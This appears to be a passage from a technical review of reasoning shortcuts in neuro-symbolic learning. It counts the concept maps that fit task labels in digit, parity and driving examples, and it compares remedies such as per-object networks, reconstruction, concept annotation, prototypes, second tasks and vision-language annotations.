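A task can fail the condition and still be safe on exhaustive data. Suppose the label is "yes" if the first digit is larger than the second and "no" otherwise. Every pair of equal digits has the label "no", so the rules are maximally ambiguous on these pairs. But a shared network that labels all 100 pairs correctly must preserve the order of the ten digits, which is only possible if it maps each digit to itself. A developer who knows which combinations the dataset contains can therefore sometimes rule out shortcuts when the general theorem does not.

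The condition can also be impossible to apply. He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that it treats a row of identical objects as a valid input, though such a row is often invalid. For instance, if the objects are the symbols of a handwritten equation, the rules return no value for a row of three plus signs.

Some of these cases need several networks, for example one for digits and another for operators. Wang and colleagues extend their theorem to these cases with a stricter version of the condition, which requires that changing the answer of any one network throughout an example always changes the label. In their example, each input has two digits from 1 to 9 and an image of either a plus or a times sign. The condition fails because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, so the labels in a dataset containing only 2s would not distinguish the two operators. The condition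 holds if the digits are limited to 3 to 9.

Using separate networks also requires the assumption that none of them is wrong on every input. Suppose two networks are trained to add digits, but the first receives only 1s and the second only 7s. They can classify these as 7 and 1, and every sum will be right. Wang and colleagues call the assumption mild and suggest that a small annotated dataset could ensure that it holds. In this task, exhaustive data would also ensure this. If the first network labels every digit t too high and the second labels every digit t too low, the sums are right, but a 9 cannot be labeled as more than 9 or a 0 as less than 0, so t must be zero.

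### The driving example with a split input

In most of the 823,543 optimal maps for the simplified driving task, a learned concept depends on several true concepts. For example, the learned red-light concept may turn on for either a red light or a pedestrian.

Suppose each learned concept can depend on at most one true concept, not necessarily the right one. It can then copy or reverse any of the three true concepts, or stay constant at either value, which gives 8 options for each learned concept and 8³ = 512 maps in all. The label depends on all three true concepts, so each learned concept must depend on a different one. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign them, and the rule determines whether each one is reversed. One of the six swaps red lights with pedestrians. Another turns on "green light" when no red light is on, and "red light" when no green light is on.

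If each learned concept must depend on its own true concept, only the correct map remains. Four of the eight combinations are enough to exclude every other map. The "go" combination shows how the model must read a lit green light, an unlit red light and an empty road. Each of the other three changes one of those facts and turns the label to "stop", so the model must register the change.

This is a strong result for a task with such an uninformative label, but it depends on the data containing those combinations. If every pedestrian in the dataset crosses in front of a red light, the pedestrian concept can take any value on those images without affecting the label, since the car stops anyway. The theorem for separate networks therefore does not cover the driving task, because its guarantee holds for any source of data and some sources would not suffice here.

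### Parity

The parity tasks show how much can depend on small details of a rule. For two bits, parity is the same as XOR. A shared per-object network can keep each bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. The constant outputs produce wrong labels, and keeping both bits is correct. Flipping both bits misreads each one but still gives the right labels, because two bits differ exactly when their opposites do, so it is the only shortcut that survives.

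With three bits, a shared network that flips one bit flips all three, which turns an odd count of 1s into an even one, so the labels rule out every shortcut. If each position has its own network, however, any two bits can flip while the third does not, and the parity stays the same. This leaves three shortcuts, one for each pair of bits. Adding a fourth bit makes a shortcut possible for a shared network again, because flipping all four bits doesn't change the parity.

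The number of optimal maps on exhaustive data for these and related tasks is as follows.

| Task | Unrestricted extractor | Separate network for each object | One shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Parity of three bits | 65,536 | 4 | 1 |
| Parity of four bits | about 2.8 × 10^14 | 8 | 2 |
| Sum of two digits | about 4.7 × 10^78 | 1 | 1 |
| Last digit of that sum | 10^100 | 10 | 2 |
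| Simplified driving | 823,543 | 1 | does not apply |

The row for the last digit shows that a small change to the rule can allow a shortcut. If the label is the whole sum, a shared network must learn the right digits. If the label is only the last digit of the sum, so that 7 + 8 gives 5, the network can read every digit as five higher, wrapping from 9 to 0. The two errors either cancel out or change the sum by 10, so the last digit stays correct even though the network misreads all ten digits.

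### Who splits the input

A per-object extractor needs someone to divide the input into objects. The digit-sum dataset already does this by providing each digit as a separate image, but a dashcam image contains the whole scene. Getting the single correct map in the driving example would require giving the pedestrian network the part of the scene with the pedestrians and nothing that reveals the lights.

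According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, this requires either hand-drawn boxes around the objects, which are seldom available, or an object detector, which introduces its own errors. A detector that can find pedestrians has usually learned from images in which people had marked them. Much of the grounding therefore comes from concept annotations in another dataset instead of from the driving labels.

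Splitting a scene into objects also doesn't rule out shortcuts within each object. Suppose two figures each have a shape and a colour, and the label is "yes" if they share a shape or share a colour. A network that processes one figure at a time cannot confuse the first figure with the second, but it can still report colour as "shape" and shape as "colour", because swapping them leaves the label unchanged. Removing that shortcut would require separate inputs for shape and colour, which cropping an image cannot provide.

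### Checking a task before training

Counting the optimal maps requires no training, so a developer can check in advance whether a restriction is enough.

He and Li turn the task into a puzzle by assuming that the network already sorts inputs into groups that match the concepts, so that one group contains all the 3s and nothing else. Training then only has to decide which name each group gets. This puzzle has one solution for addition and multiplication of digits, but more than one for XOR and for addition modulo a number from 2 to 10.

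For tasks with one solution, they prove that the expected concept error is at most ε once the number of examples exceeds

(1/κ) · log(|B| / ε)

where |B| is the number of possible combinations and κ is the probability of the rarest one. For pairs of digits that are all equally common, |B| is 100 and κ is 0.01, so about 920 examples bring the error below 1%. That is roughly how many random pairs it takes before any of the 100 is unlikely to be missing. The formula contains no measure of the network's capacity, unlike the theorem of Wang and colleagues, because the network has already learned to tell the digits apart by assumption. He and Li suggest that pre-training on unlabelled images can bring this about. Where it does not, the theorem offers no guarantee.

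Their analysis also shows that if several solutions exist and disagree about d of the L possible names, and all L are equally common, the average error is at most d/L. With sums that keep only the remainder after division by 9, the solutions disagree only about 0 and 9, which leave the same remainder, so at most 20% of digits can be wrong. A developer can use this analysis to identify which concepts are at risk, which is not possible from a count of maps.

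Such equations soon become impossible to work through by hand, because n yes/no concepts give 2^n combinations and (2^n)^(2^n) maps, or about 1.8 × 10^19 maps for four concepts. The survey describes countrss, a tool that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024. It represents a map as a grid of zeros and ones showing which true concept each learned concept follows. It then writes the rules and the data as a logical formula that only the optimal maps satisfy, and a general-purpose program estimates the number of solutions to within a chosen margin of the true count, with a chosen probability.

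The tool assumes an extractor that handles the concepts separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current programs. A count of zero shortcuts applies only to a network built that way. A developer who obtained this count for the driving task and then trained one network on whole scenes would have no guarantee against shortcuts.

A quicker test checks whether the model could swap any pair of concepts without breaking the task's rules. The task passes if no such swap is possible. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that a task without shortcuts must pass this test, provided there are as many concept names as kinds of image, but found that a task with shortcuts can pass it too. Their counterexample has three kinds of image, with the true values 0, 1 and 2, and two rules. The second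 value must be one more than the first, and the third must be one more than the second, with counting starting again from 0 after 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the model can read the three images as 1, 2 and 0, or as 2, 0 and 1, and both rules still hold. The pairwise test misses these shortcuts because they change all three values at once.

Takemura and colleagues therefore use a solver for the search, a program that looks for any assignment satisfying a list of logical conditions. The developer supplies the rules, the names and the intended map, and the solver first confirms that the intended map obeys the rules. It then excludes that map and looks for another that obeys them. If the search is complete and finds nothing, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for. On eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 concepts, each run took about half a second or less.

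The phrase "of the kind searched for" is needed because their main algorithm considers only maps that give every kind of image a different name. One of the benchmark tasks uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The solver finds no shortcuts for this task under that restriction, but two without it. In one of them the network reads a 2 as 3, a 3 as 2 and a 4 as 3, which still gives the correct sums 5 and 6. Takemura and colleagues ran and reported both versions, and a developer should do the same unless something else prevents the network from giving different digits the same name.

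The results for larger tasks are harder to interpret. For the full driving dataset, the search stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts, but it applied the rules to only a handful of synthetic examples. Adding examples can only remove shortcuts, so the full dataset could still have none. Finding no shortcuts on those few examples would have ruled them out for the whole dataset.

They also proved that no method is likely to be fast for every task. A single wrong map that fits the rules shows that a task is unsafe, and such a map is easy to check. Showing that no wrong map exists is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Developers can also remove shortcuts by fixing the names of some images in advance, but choosing the smallest sufficient set from a list of options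 is NP-hard. Some cases are easy, such as the counterexample with three values, where fixing one name settles the other two.

### Training objectives that need no annotation

A developer who cannot split the input can instead change the training objective. Several common loss terms need neither concept annotations nor extra labels, and they differ in which wrong maps they exclude.

Reconstruction has the clearest effect. A second network, the decoder, must rebuild the image from the predicted concepts. If the extractor gives the same output for a pedestrian and for a red light, the decoder cannot rebuild both images correctly. A model can therefore rebuild its inputs well only if different combinations of true concepts lead to different learned ones. In the driving example, each of the seven "stop" combinations must then map to a different one of the seven, which leaves 7! = 5,040 optimal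 maps out of 823,543.

Requiring reconstruction excludes more than 99% of the maps, including the one that merges pedestrians with red lights, because it forces the model to keep the concepts apart. It doesn't ensure that each concept has the right name, so the map that swaps the two remains: a decoder can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever the red-light concept is on. An autonomous ambulance that used the swapped concepts would still drive at people in an emergency. On average, a map picked at random from the remaining 5,040 gets one of the seven "stop" combinations right, the same number as a map picked at random from the original 823,543.

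The two kinds of restriction can complement each other. In the benchmark task with the digits 0 to 4, both shortcuts available to a shared per-object network merge two digits, so adding a reconstruction term would leave only the correct map. It would not help with XOR, because flipping both bits does not merge any values.

Reconstruction can also fail to keep concepts separate. Besides the concepts, the decoder usually needs a description of style, such as the handwriting. If that description is unrestricted, it can encode the difference between a pedestrian and a red light, so the extractor can merge the two concepts again. The survey raises a more practical difficulty with street scenes, which are mostly background. A decoder cannot rebuild a pedestrian well unless something first separates the pedestrian from the rest of the image, and developers may again need boxes or outlines to do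 this.

Contrastive learning does not need a decoder. The developer makes two copies of an image, alters them slightly, for instance by shifting or rotating them, and trains the extractor to give both copies the same concepts and other images different ones. According to the survey, this discourages merging much as reconstruction does and is easier to train, but nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts. Contrastive learning cannot detect a swap of names, because images that shared concepts before the swap still share them afterward.

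The method also depends on which alterations the developer chooses. Turning a 6 upside down makes a 9, so training the network to treat the two alike would teach it a mistake. The rule that other images should differ can also be wrong, because two photographs of the same kind of scene should often have identical concepts. With only eight combinations of concepts available, any nine images must include at least two with the same combination.

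Entropy maximisation, the extra term mentioned earlier, takes even less computation. It kept a network from classifying every digit as 0 by rewarding an even spread of predictions over a batch of images. If all eight driving combinations are equally common and the extractor is always certain, a perfectly even spread requires it to use all eight outputs equally often. The maps that do this and give correct labels are the same 5,040 that reconstruction allows.

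Neither condition holds in general. An extractor that divides its probability equally among all seven "stop" combinations whenever the car must stop also produces an even average, without distinguishing between them. If the true concepts are not equally common, the entropy term works against the correct solution. Suppose 5% of images contain a pedestrian. A correct pedestrian concept has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, while one active in half the images would have the maximum of 1 bit. A model could move towards that maximum by falsely reporting pedestrians at red lights, where the car stops anyway. Marconato and colleagues note that no formal result shows that entropy maximisation reduces the number of shortcuts.

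Smoothing prevents the extractor from becoming too confident. Yang and colleagues formalise it as a limit, η, on the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that the extractor gives to any combinations. This limit rules out every deterministic map, including the correct one. It still allows mixtures, such as an extractor that gives equal probability to two combinations with the same label and learns nothing about which is true.

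Yang and colleagues proved that smoothing makes the shortcut risk finite. With C combinations and a knowledge complexity of D, the average gap between concept loss and label loss is at most

½ ln(C − D) + ln η + ½ ln C

In the driving example, C is 8 and D is 1.75 if all combinations are equally common. With η = 10, the bound is about 4.26. The same limit on confidence also keeps the probability of every combination at or above 1/71, so the concept loss cannot exceed ln 71, or about 4.26. An extractor that ignored the image and gave each combination a probability of 1/8 would have a concept loss of only 2.08. The guarantee rules out extreme confidence in a wrong answer, but an extractor can satisfy it without having learned anything about the concepts. Neither more data nor more informative rules can bring the bound down to zero.

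They derive a second bound by assuming that pre-training on annotated data has left every wrong combination with a probability of at most some small ε. If ε is 0.01, the seven wrong combinations in the driving example have a total probability of at most 7%. The true one then has at least 93%, so the concepts are nearly correct before the labels contribute anything.

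## The case for further supervision: concept labels, examples of each concept and second tasks

Reconstruction and similar loss terms can keep a network from merging two concepts, but they do not determine which of the two gets the name "pedestrian". That information has to come from something other than the original task's labels. Developers can have a person mark the concepts in some of the training images, or they can try a substitute that takes less work: one example of each concept, labels from a second task, an extra rule, or annotations from another model.

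### Annotating the concepts

Concept supervision adds a term to the training objective that rewards correct concepts directly. In the version that Marconato and colleagues analyse in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, training maximizes the average of

log p(y | x) + w · Σ_i log p(C_i = g_i | x)

The sum runs over the concepts annotated in image x, g_i is the annotation for concept i, and w sets how much the annotations count. An image without annotations contributes only the first term.

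Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no lights, but the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.99 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01. Training on the label "stop" barely changes the extractor. But annotating the pedestrian adds a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, which shrinks only if the extractor raises the probability of "pedestrian".

The annotations also add a condition to the count. Besides keeping every label right, an optimal map must now satisfy α_i(g) = g_i for every concept i that someone has annotated in combination g. With exhaustive data and an unrestricted extractor, a full annotation of ν_y of the combinations that lead to label y leaves

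number of optimal maps = Π_y |C_y|^(|C_y| − ν_y)

In the driving example, the labels already settle the "go" combination. Full annotation of s of the seven "stop" combinations therefore leaves 7^(7−s) maps.

| Annotations in the driving example | Optimal maps left | Pedestrian concept certain to be right? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 823,543 | No |
| All concepts in one "stop" combination | 117,649 | No |
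| All concepts in three "stop" combinations | 2,401 | No |
| All concepts in six "stop" combinations | 7 | No |
| Pedestrian only, in every combination | 6,912 | Yes |
| Pedestrian and red light, in every combination | 64 | Yes |
| All concepts in every combination | 1 | Yes |

Six full annotations still leave seven maps because each annotation fixes the map for only one combination. If the missing combination is "pedestrian only", the extractor can map it to any of the seven "stop" combinations, three of which contain no pedestrian. A similar rule with n yes/no concepts and a single "go" combination has 2^n − 1 "stop" combinations, and an unrestricted extractor needs annotations for all of them. With 20 concepts, that is 1,048,575 annotations. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues describe this exponential number of annotations as the worst case for concept supervision.

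The row for pedestrians suggests the less demanding goal of getting just that concept right. Four of the eight combinations contain a pedestrian. All four lead to "stop", and each can map to any of the four, which gives 4^4 = 256 possibilities. The three "stop" combinations without a pedestrian give another 3^3 = 27, and 256 × 27 = 6,912. That is almost a thousand times as many maps as six full annotations leave, but the result is safer because every map recognises pedestrians, so the autonomous ambulance would stop for people under any of them. The extractor may still read a red light as no light at all.

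A developer who knows which mistakes would be dangerous can therefore annotate one concept instead of all of them. For the BDD-OIA training set, full annotation takes 336,000 yes/no answers, while a single concept takes 16,000. This reduces the number of answers per image, but in theory an unrestricted extractor still needs pedestrian labels for every combination of concepts, because it could recognise pedestrians at red lights and miss them everywhere else.

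Restricting the extractor greatly reduces the number of annotations needed, because an annotation for one combination then carries over to others. If each learned concept can depend on at most one true concept, only six maps fit the driving labels (see the previous section). One fully annotated image of "pedestrian only" and one of "red light only" rule out all but the correct one.

Digits show the same effect. With the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, a shared per-object network can add any whole number from 0 to 5 to its readings of 0, 2 and 4 and still get every sum right, provided it subtracts the same number from its readings of 6 and 8. Annotating one digit fixes that number, and therefore the readings of all five digits. The MNIST-EvenOdd benchmark includes these sums and four sums of odd digits with the same structure, so it has 6 × 6 = 36 optimal maps. (Marconato and colleagues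 give 49, but each half of the equations has six solutions, not seven.) Annotating every 4 and every 9 leaves only the correct map.

Annotations also rule out more maps when combined with reconstruction. In the driving example, s full annotations plus a reconstruction term leave (7 − s)! maps, so five annotations leave two maps and six leave one. Without reconstruction, five annotations leave 49 maps.

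Some researchers use annotations only after training, to work out what each learned concept means. Marconato and colleagues warn in their survey that this works only if the extractor has learned the right concepts under the wrong names. An engineer can swap the names back if the extractor has swapped pedestrians with red lights, but renaming doesn't help if it has merged them, because its output no longer distinguishes the two.

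Human annotations can also be wrong. In BDD-OIA, many frames have the label that permits a left turn, but their annotations mark the concepts required for a left turn as absent. The rules and the annotations then give the extractor conflicting training targets. A developer with a small annotation budget can prioritize the concepts about which a model is least certain, as the next section explains.

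### A few examples of each concept

Annotating thousands of images may be unnecessary if images of the same concept resemble each other. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, build on this idea with prototypes. Their extractor has an embedding network f for each concept, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and so into a point in space. A person labels a few images for each value of the concept. The prototype m_v for a value v is the average position of the images with that label. A new image gets the value v with probability

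p(v | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_v‖²) / Σ_u exp(−‖f(x) − m_u‖²)

where u runs over all values of the concept. If an image lies at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "pedestrian" and 4 from the one for "no pedestrian", the probability of "pedestrian" is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95.

Training adjusts the embeddings to meet two goals. Images without concept labels must get concepts that fit their task labels under the rules, as in any neuro-symbolic predictor. Images with concept labels that were not averaged into a prototype must end up near the right one. With only one concept-labelled image per value, none are left for the second goal, and that image only sets the prototype's position.

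Andolfi and Giunchiglia derive how the rules move an embedding and find that nearby prototypes have more influence than distant ones. They see this as the advantage over a standard network, but the same formula holds for a standard network with a softmax final layer. Expanding the squared distance turns the prototype formula into such a layer, with weights 2m_v and offsets −‖m_v‖² for each prototype m_v. The difference is that these weights always follow from the labelled images, whereas training can set a standard network's weights freely. The name "pedestrian" therefore stays tied to images that a person has labelled.

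That attachment is enough only if the images are separable, meaning that all images with the same value of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, though not necessarily the right one. If one of those images is labelled, it coincides with its own prototype, so every other image with that value must also lie closest to the right one. Under this assumption, Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled example per value leaves no more optimal maps than annotating that value in every image.

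The separability assumption excludes much of the problem from the start. Without it, a flexible network could place the one labelled pedestrian correctly and put all other pedestrians next to the "no pedestrian" prototype.

The guarantee also needs each embedding to respond only to its own concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia say that their design ensures this by using a separate network per concept, but a network that receives the whole street scene can still respond to the wrong part of it. Suppose a person fully annotates three scenes that together include every value of every concept: one with only a green light, one with nothing in it, and one with both a red light and a pedestrian. An extractor that swaps pedestrians with red lights gets the concepts right in all three, sorts the remaining images into clean clusters and predicts the correct label for every scene. Adding a scene with a pedestrian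 and no red light would exclude this extractor. When the networks receive whole scenes, the examples have to show the concepts varying separately, and the number of examples matters less.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested prototypes on MNIST-EvenOdd, BDD-OIA and Kand-Logic. Each Kand-Logic image contains geometric figures, and its label depends on a pattern in their shapes and colours. They compared prototypes with the same predictors trained without any annotations, and with predictors whose extractors they had first trained on the same labelled images. For the two synthetic tasks, this pre-training also used more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images. The ranges cover DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The driving row covers only DeepProbLog and gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a concept or reports one that is absent.

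| Task | Labelled images | No annotations | Pre-training | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd (concept accuracy) | 10 | 8–13% | 51–64% | 95–98% |
| Kand-Logic (concept accuracy) | 9 | 35–39% | 90–92% | 91–94% |
| BDD-OIA (concept F1) | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

One labelled image of each digit raises accuracy from near or below chance to nearly 100%. In Kand-Logic, most of the improvement comes from the examples themselves, and pre-training on them works almost as well as using prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the small difference to how uniform the shapes and colours are.

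The result on driving data is weak. A score of 0.16 means that most of the concepts are still unusable, and the variation between runs, about 0.15, is larger than the improvement. However, the prototypes did make the extractor use a wider range of concept combinations. The assumptions also fit street scenes poorly. The dataset lists "person" as a reason to stop in only 163 frames, so 126 frames chosen at random would include about one of them, and a person far down the road may not look much like the person in that frame.

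Another driving experiment varied the number of images that had driving labels but no concept annotations. As the developers added more of these images, the concept score of a standard DeepProbLog model fell sharply, even though its set of annotated images stayed the same. The prototype model's score changed much less. This fits the theory, because the extra images give a standard network more to fit but no further information about the concepts.

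Annotating every 4 and 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd leaves only the correct concept map, but trained models can still fail to learn it. The annotations number in the thousands, since half of the eight sums contain a 4 or a 9. Even with these labels, concept F1 scores were only 0.01 for DeepProbLog, 0.12 for Logic Tensor Networks and 0.22 for the semantic loss. These runs must have stopped short of the best possible training score, since only the correct concepts attain it. Adding entropy maximisation raised the first two F1 scores to 0.96 and 0.98, but the semantic loss only to 0.31. Prototypes reached at least 0.95 in all three designs with ten labelled images.

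The method performs much worse when some concept values have no labelled image. It places the prototype for such a value at random near the average of the known prototypes, which requires labelled images for at least two other values. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one value lacked an example and to 0.42 when two did. Without any annotations, it was 0.25.

With prototypes, the developer must still turn each task's rules into a loss that training can optimise. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, replace that loss with a list of valid answers. Before training, a solver or a simple program generates combinations that obey the rules. If two digits must sum to 10, there are nine valid pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. The method scores each candidate by the probability that the prototypes assign to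 its digits, turns the scores into weights, and trains the network to match the weighted average. If the images resemble the labelled 2 and 8, the pair 2 and 8 gets most of the weight. Between updates, a random search swaps in other valid candidates.

With one labelled image per digit and altered copies of each, this method classified 96% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd correctly, averaged over ten runs. An earlier method that searches valid answers without prototypes classified 27% correctly. On small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits, labelled only as valid or invalid, the two methods classified 99% and 32% of the digits correctly. Those board labels cannot determine which digit is which, because swapping all the 1s and 2s on a valid board leaves it valid.

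Galván-López and colleagues also reran Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method with the semantic loss on MNIST-EvenOdd. It averaged 85% of digits correct, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs, compared with an average of 98% in the original experiments. They attribute the spread to runs that collapsed into shortcuts. One example per digit therefore helps a great deal on average, but a developer who trains a single model cannot rely on it.

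Their explanation of why the new method works is less well supported. They describe the labelled examples as the main mechanism, but in their Sudoku test, removing the prototype anchor lowered digit accuracy only to 90%, while keeping one candidate per board instead of several lowered it to 73%. They have not yet tested the method on driving scenes.

### Labels from a second task

A developer without pedestrian annotations may still have other labels that depend on pedestrians. Multi-task learning can use these labels by training one extractor on several tasks at once, each with its own rules. Marconato and colleagues prove that a map is optimal for the joint objective only if it gives correct labels for every task, as if all the rules belonged to a single task.

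Suppose every driving scene has a second label giving the correct action for an ambulance in an emergency, which is to go unless there is a pedestrian. This label is "stop" exactly when a pedestrian is present, so it leaves the same 6,912 maps as annotating pedestrians, without anyone having to mark pedestrians in the images. The extractor recognises pedestrians under all of these maps, so training with the second label rules out the shortcut that an emergency would otherwise have revealed after deployment.

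The second label has to apply to the same scenes as the first. If it comes from separate recordings that look different, for instance because an ambulance's camera sits higher, an unrestricted extractor could recognise pedestrians in those recordings and still treat them as red lights in the ordinary ones.

With an unrestricted extractor, second tasks require at least as much information as concept labels do. To rule out every incorrect map, the tasks together must give each combination of concepts a different set of labels. The original driving label is "stop" for seven combinations, which the second tasks must tell apart. Two more yes/no labels can separate at most four groups, so at least three are needed, the same as the number of concepts. The advantage of second tasks is that their labels can come from recorded actions and outcomes, which are often easier to obtain than concept annotations.

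The choice of tasks to pair matters as much as the number of tasks. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues return to a network that reads one digit at a time and sees only the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). They point out that adding a label for whether the first digit is larger than the second does not remove all the shortcuts, and recommend adding the product instead. According to the survey, the sum and product together leave only the correct map.

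The calculation gives four maps. Two digits with sum 9 and product 20 must be 4 and 5, but either can come first because order does not affect addition or multiplication. The network can classify every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, and it can independently swap 2 with 3.

| Labels for the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 | Optimal maps |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
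| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

The product is still the better second task to use with the sum, and adding the comparison then removes the remaining ambiguity. Adding one pair that mixes the two groups also removes it. If the network must also get the sum 7 and the product 12 for the pair 4, 3, it has to read the 4 as 4 and the 3 as 3, which determines how it reads the 5 and the 2 as well.

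The survey's claim does hold for the dataset that Marconato and colleagues used in their earlier work, which contains the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The sums alone allow one shortcut, which maps 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 4. The products alone leave 2 undetermined and allow 1 and 3 to be swapped. Together, the sums and products allow only the correct map, because 0 and 1 each appear in two pairs and a misreading in one pair causes an error in another.

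Digits shared between pairs do not constrain an extractor that reads both images jointly. Even with all 100 pairs in the data, it can report any two different digits in the wrong order. There are 45 sets of two different digits, and the extractor can read the two orderings of each set in four ways. The sum and the product together therefore leave 4^45, or about 1.2 × 10^27, possible maps, compared with 4.7 × 10^78 for the sum alone. The remaining mistakes are mild because the extractor always reports the right two digits, and a label for which image shows the larger digit would remove them all.

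### Adding to the rules

Developers can sometimes remove an ambiguity without new data by adding another true rule about the concepts. The survey's example is the rule that a red light and a green light are never on together. This excludes an extractor that swaps pedestrians with red lights, because it would label a pedestrian at a green light as a red light and a green light on together, as long as the data include pedestrians at green lights.

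The rule still allows some confusion between pedestrians and red lights. If red and green never occur together, six true combinations remain, and five of them lead to "stop". Without the rule, an unrestricted extractor could map each of these five to any of the seven combinations that lead to "stop", which gives 7^5 = 16,807 maps. With the rule, each can map to only five, which leaves 5^5 = 3,125 maps. Some of these maps still label a pedestrian as a red light whenever no green light is on.

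Rule editing is limited because a correct rule about the concepts can exclude only combinations that never occur. In a digit-sum task, any two digits can appear side by side, so there is no correct restriction to add, and changing the rule of addition would make the labels wrong. Marconato and colleagues conclude that editing cannot help with any variant of that task. The same reasoning applies to XOR when all four combinations of bits occur.

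Where a restriction exists, someone has to know it and state it correctly. At a junction with separate signals for each lane, a dashcam can show a red and a green light at once, and a rule that forbids this combination would force the extractor to misread one of them. The survey lists no benchmark on which anyone has tested rule editing as a remedy, so only the counts support it.

### Annotations from vision-language models

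Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, can answer questions such as "Is there a pedestrian in this picture?" A developer can therefore use one to annotate every training image at little cost. Several recent designs do this for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then compute the label from them, usually with a learned layer instead of given rules.

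Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested such models and found that the machine's annotations differed noticeably from those of experts on some tasks. They also found that a model's concept accuracy was only weakly related to its scores on other measures of concept quality, so a developer cannot take good agreement with the annotations as proof of good concepts.

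*Bongard in Wonderland* (2024) found that models of that period also struggled with some simple visual ideas. It tested them on Bongard puzzles, in which the solver must find the property that separates two sets of drawings. The survey cites it as evidence that large pretrained models can get even basic concepts wrong. Both tests used models that are now several generations old, so their error rates should not be applied to the models of late 2026. Researchers were still looking for ways to supplement machine annotations this year. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), for example, uses a small number of annotations to refine concept bottleneck models guided by a vision-language model.

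The type of annotation error matters more than the error rate. If an annotating model gets 5% of pedestrian annotations wrong at random, an extractor with enough data learns to give the true answer a probability of about 0.95, and its most likely answer is still correct. But if the annotating model consistently misses people in dark clothing at night, the extractor learns to miss them too, and a larger dataset contains more of the same errors.

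The driving labels reveal few of these mistakes. An annotating model can get any one of three concepts wrong in any of the eight combinations, which makes 24 possible single errors. Only six of them contradict the label by turning a "stop" combination into a "go" combination or the reverse. A missed pedestrian contradicts it only when the green light is on and the red light is off. In the other three combinations with a pedestrian, the car stops anyway, so the false annotation fits both the rules and the label.

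## The case for accepting the ambiguity and reporting it

Removing every shortcut takes annotations, extra labels or restrictions that a developer may be unable to supply. Some researchers therefore propose accepting the ambiguity. A developer can ignore it where it does no harm, correct the concept names after training, or train a model whose uncertainty shows users which concepts the labels do not determine.

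### Where shortcuts do no harm

If a car must stop for any obstacle, its driving does not depend on whether the extractor can tell a fallen branch from a parked trailer. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues use obstacle type as an example of a distinction that the final prediction does not need. They advise developers to use annotations for higher-stakes distinctions, such as telling pedestrians from red lights. A developer who wants only correct labels that obey the rules would gain nothing by fixing the model's other confusions.

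The argument stops holding when people reuse the concepts under new rules, rely on them as explanations or verify properties stated in terms of them. It can also fail on the original task if the training data did not cover every combination of concepts. For example, MNIST-Half, the benchmark described earlier, uses the digits 0 to 4 but has only four sums in its training data. The shortcut that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 fits those sums but gives 5 instead of 7 for 3 + 4. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained DeepProbLog on this benchmark, and it got 98% of sums right for pairs of digits seen in training and 6% for all other pairs.

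Exhaustive data would prevent this, because an optimal map would then give the correct label for every combination. Anyone who relies on the harmlessness argument therefore needs to know that the training data covered every combination the model will encounter, and few real datasets come with that guarantee.

### Renaming concepts after training

An engineer can correct the names of concepts after training only if the extractor has not merged them. XOR with a shared per-object network is among the easiest cases, because the engineer needs only one annotated digit to tell whether the network has flipped the bits.

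The driving example is much harder. Only 5,040 of its 823,543 optimal maps keep all eight combinations distinct, which would allow a translation table from learned to true combinations to undo the mistake. Renaming or reversing individual concepts is enough for only six of them. The survey therefore suggests first adding a loss term that discourages merging combinations, and only then trying to rename concepts.

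In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) worked out when learned variables can be reliably matched to named concepts. They assume an earlier method has recovered the true variables, up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. For each named concept, they fit a regression on all the learned variables at once. A group lasso penalty pushes the coefficients of irrelevant variables towards zero, and the variable with the largest remaining coefficients is the match.

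Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the transformations are linear in features chosen beforehand, the method finds the right match with high probability given enough annotated examples. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples and grows only slowly with the number of concepts. But the constants in the bound are large. For three concepts, a signal ten times as strong as the noise, and correlations of at most 1/28 between the learned variables, the bound guarantees all three matches with 95% probability from about 2,000 examples. The bound is cautious, since they report good results with few labels. For a more flexible version based on kernels, they prove only that the matches become correct as the data grow without limit.

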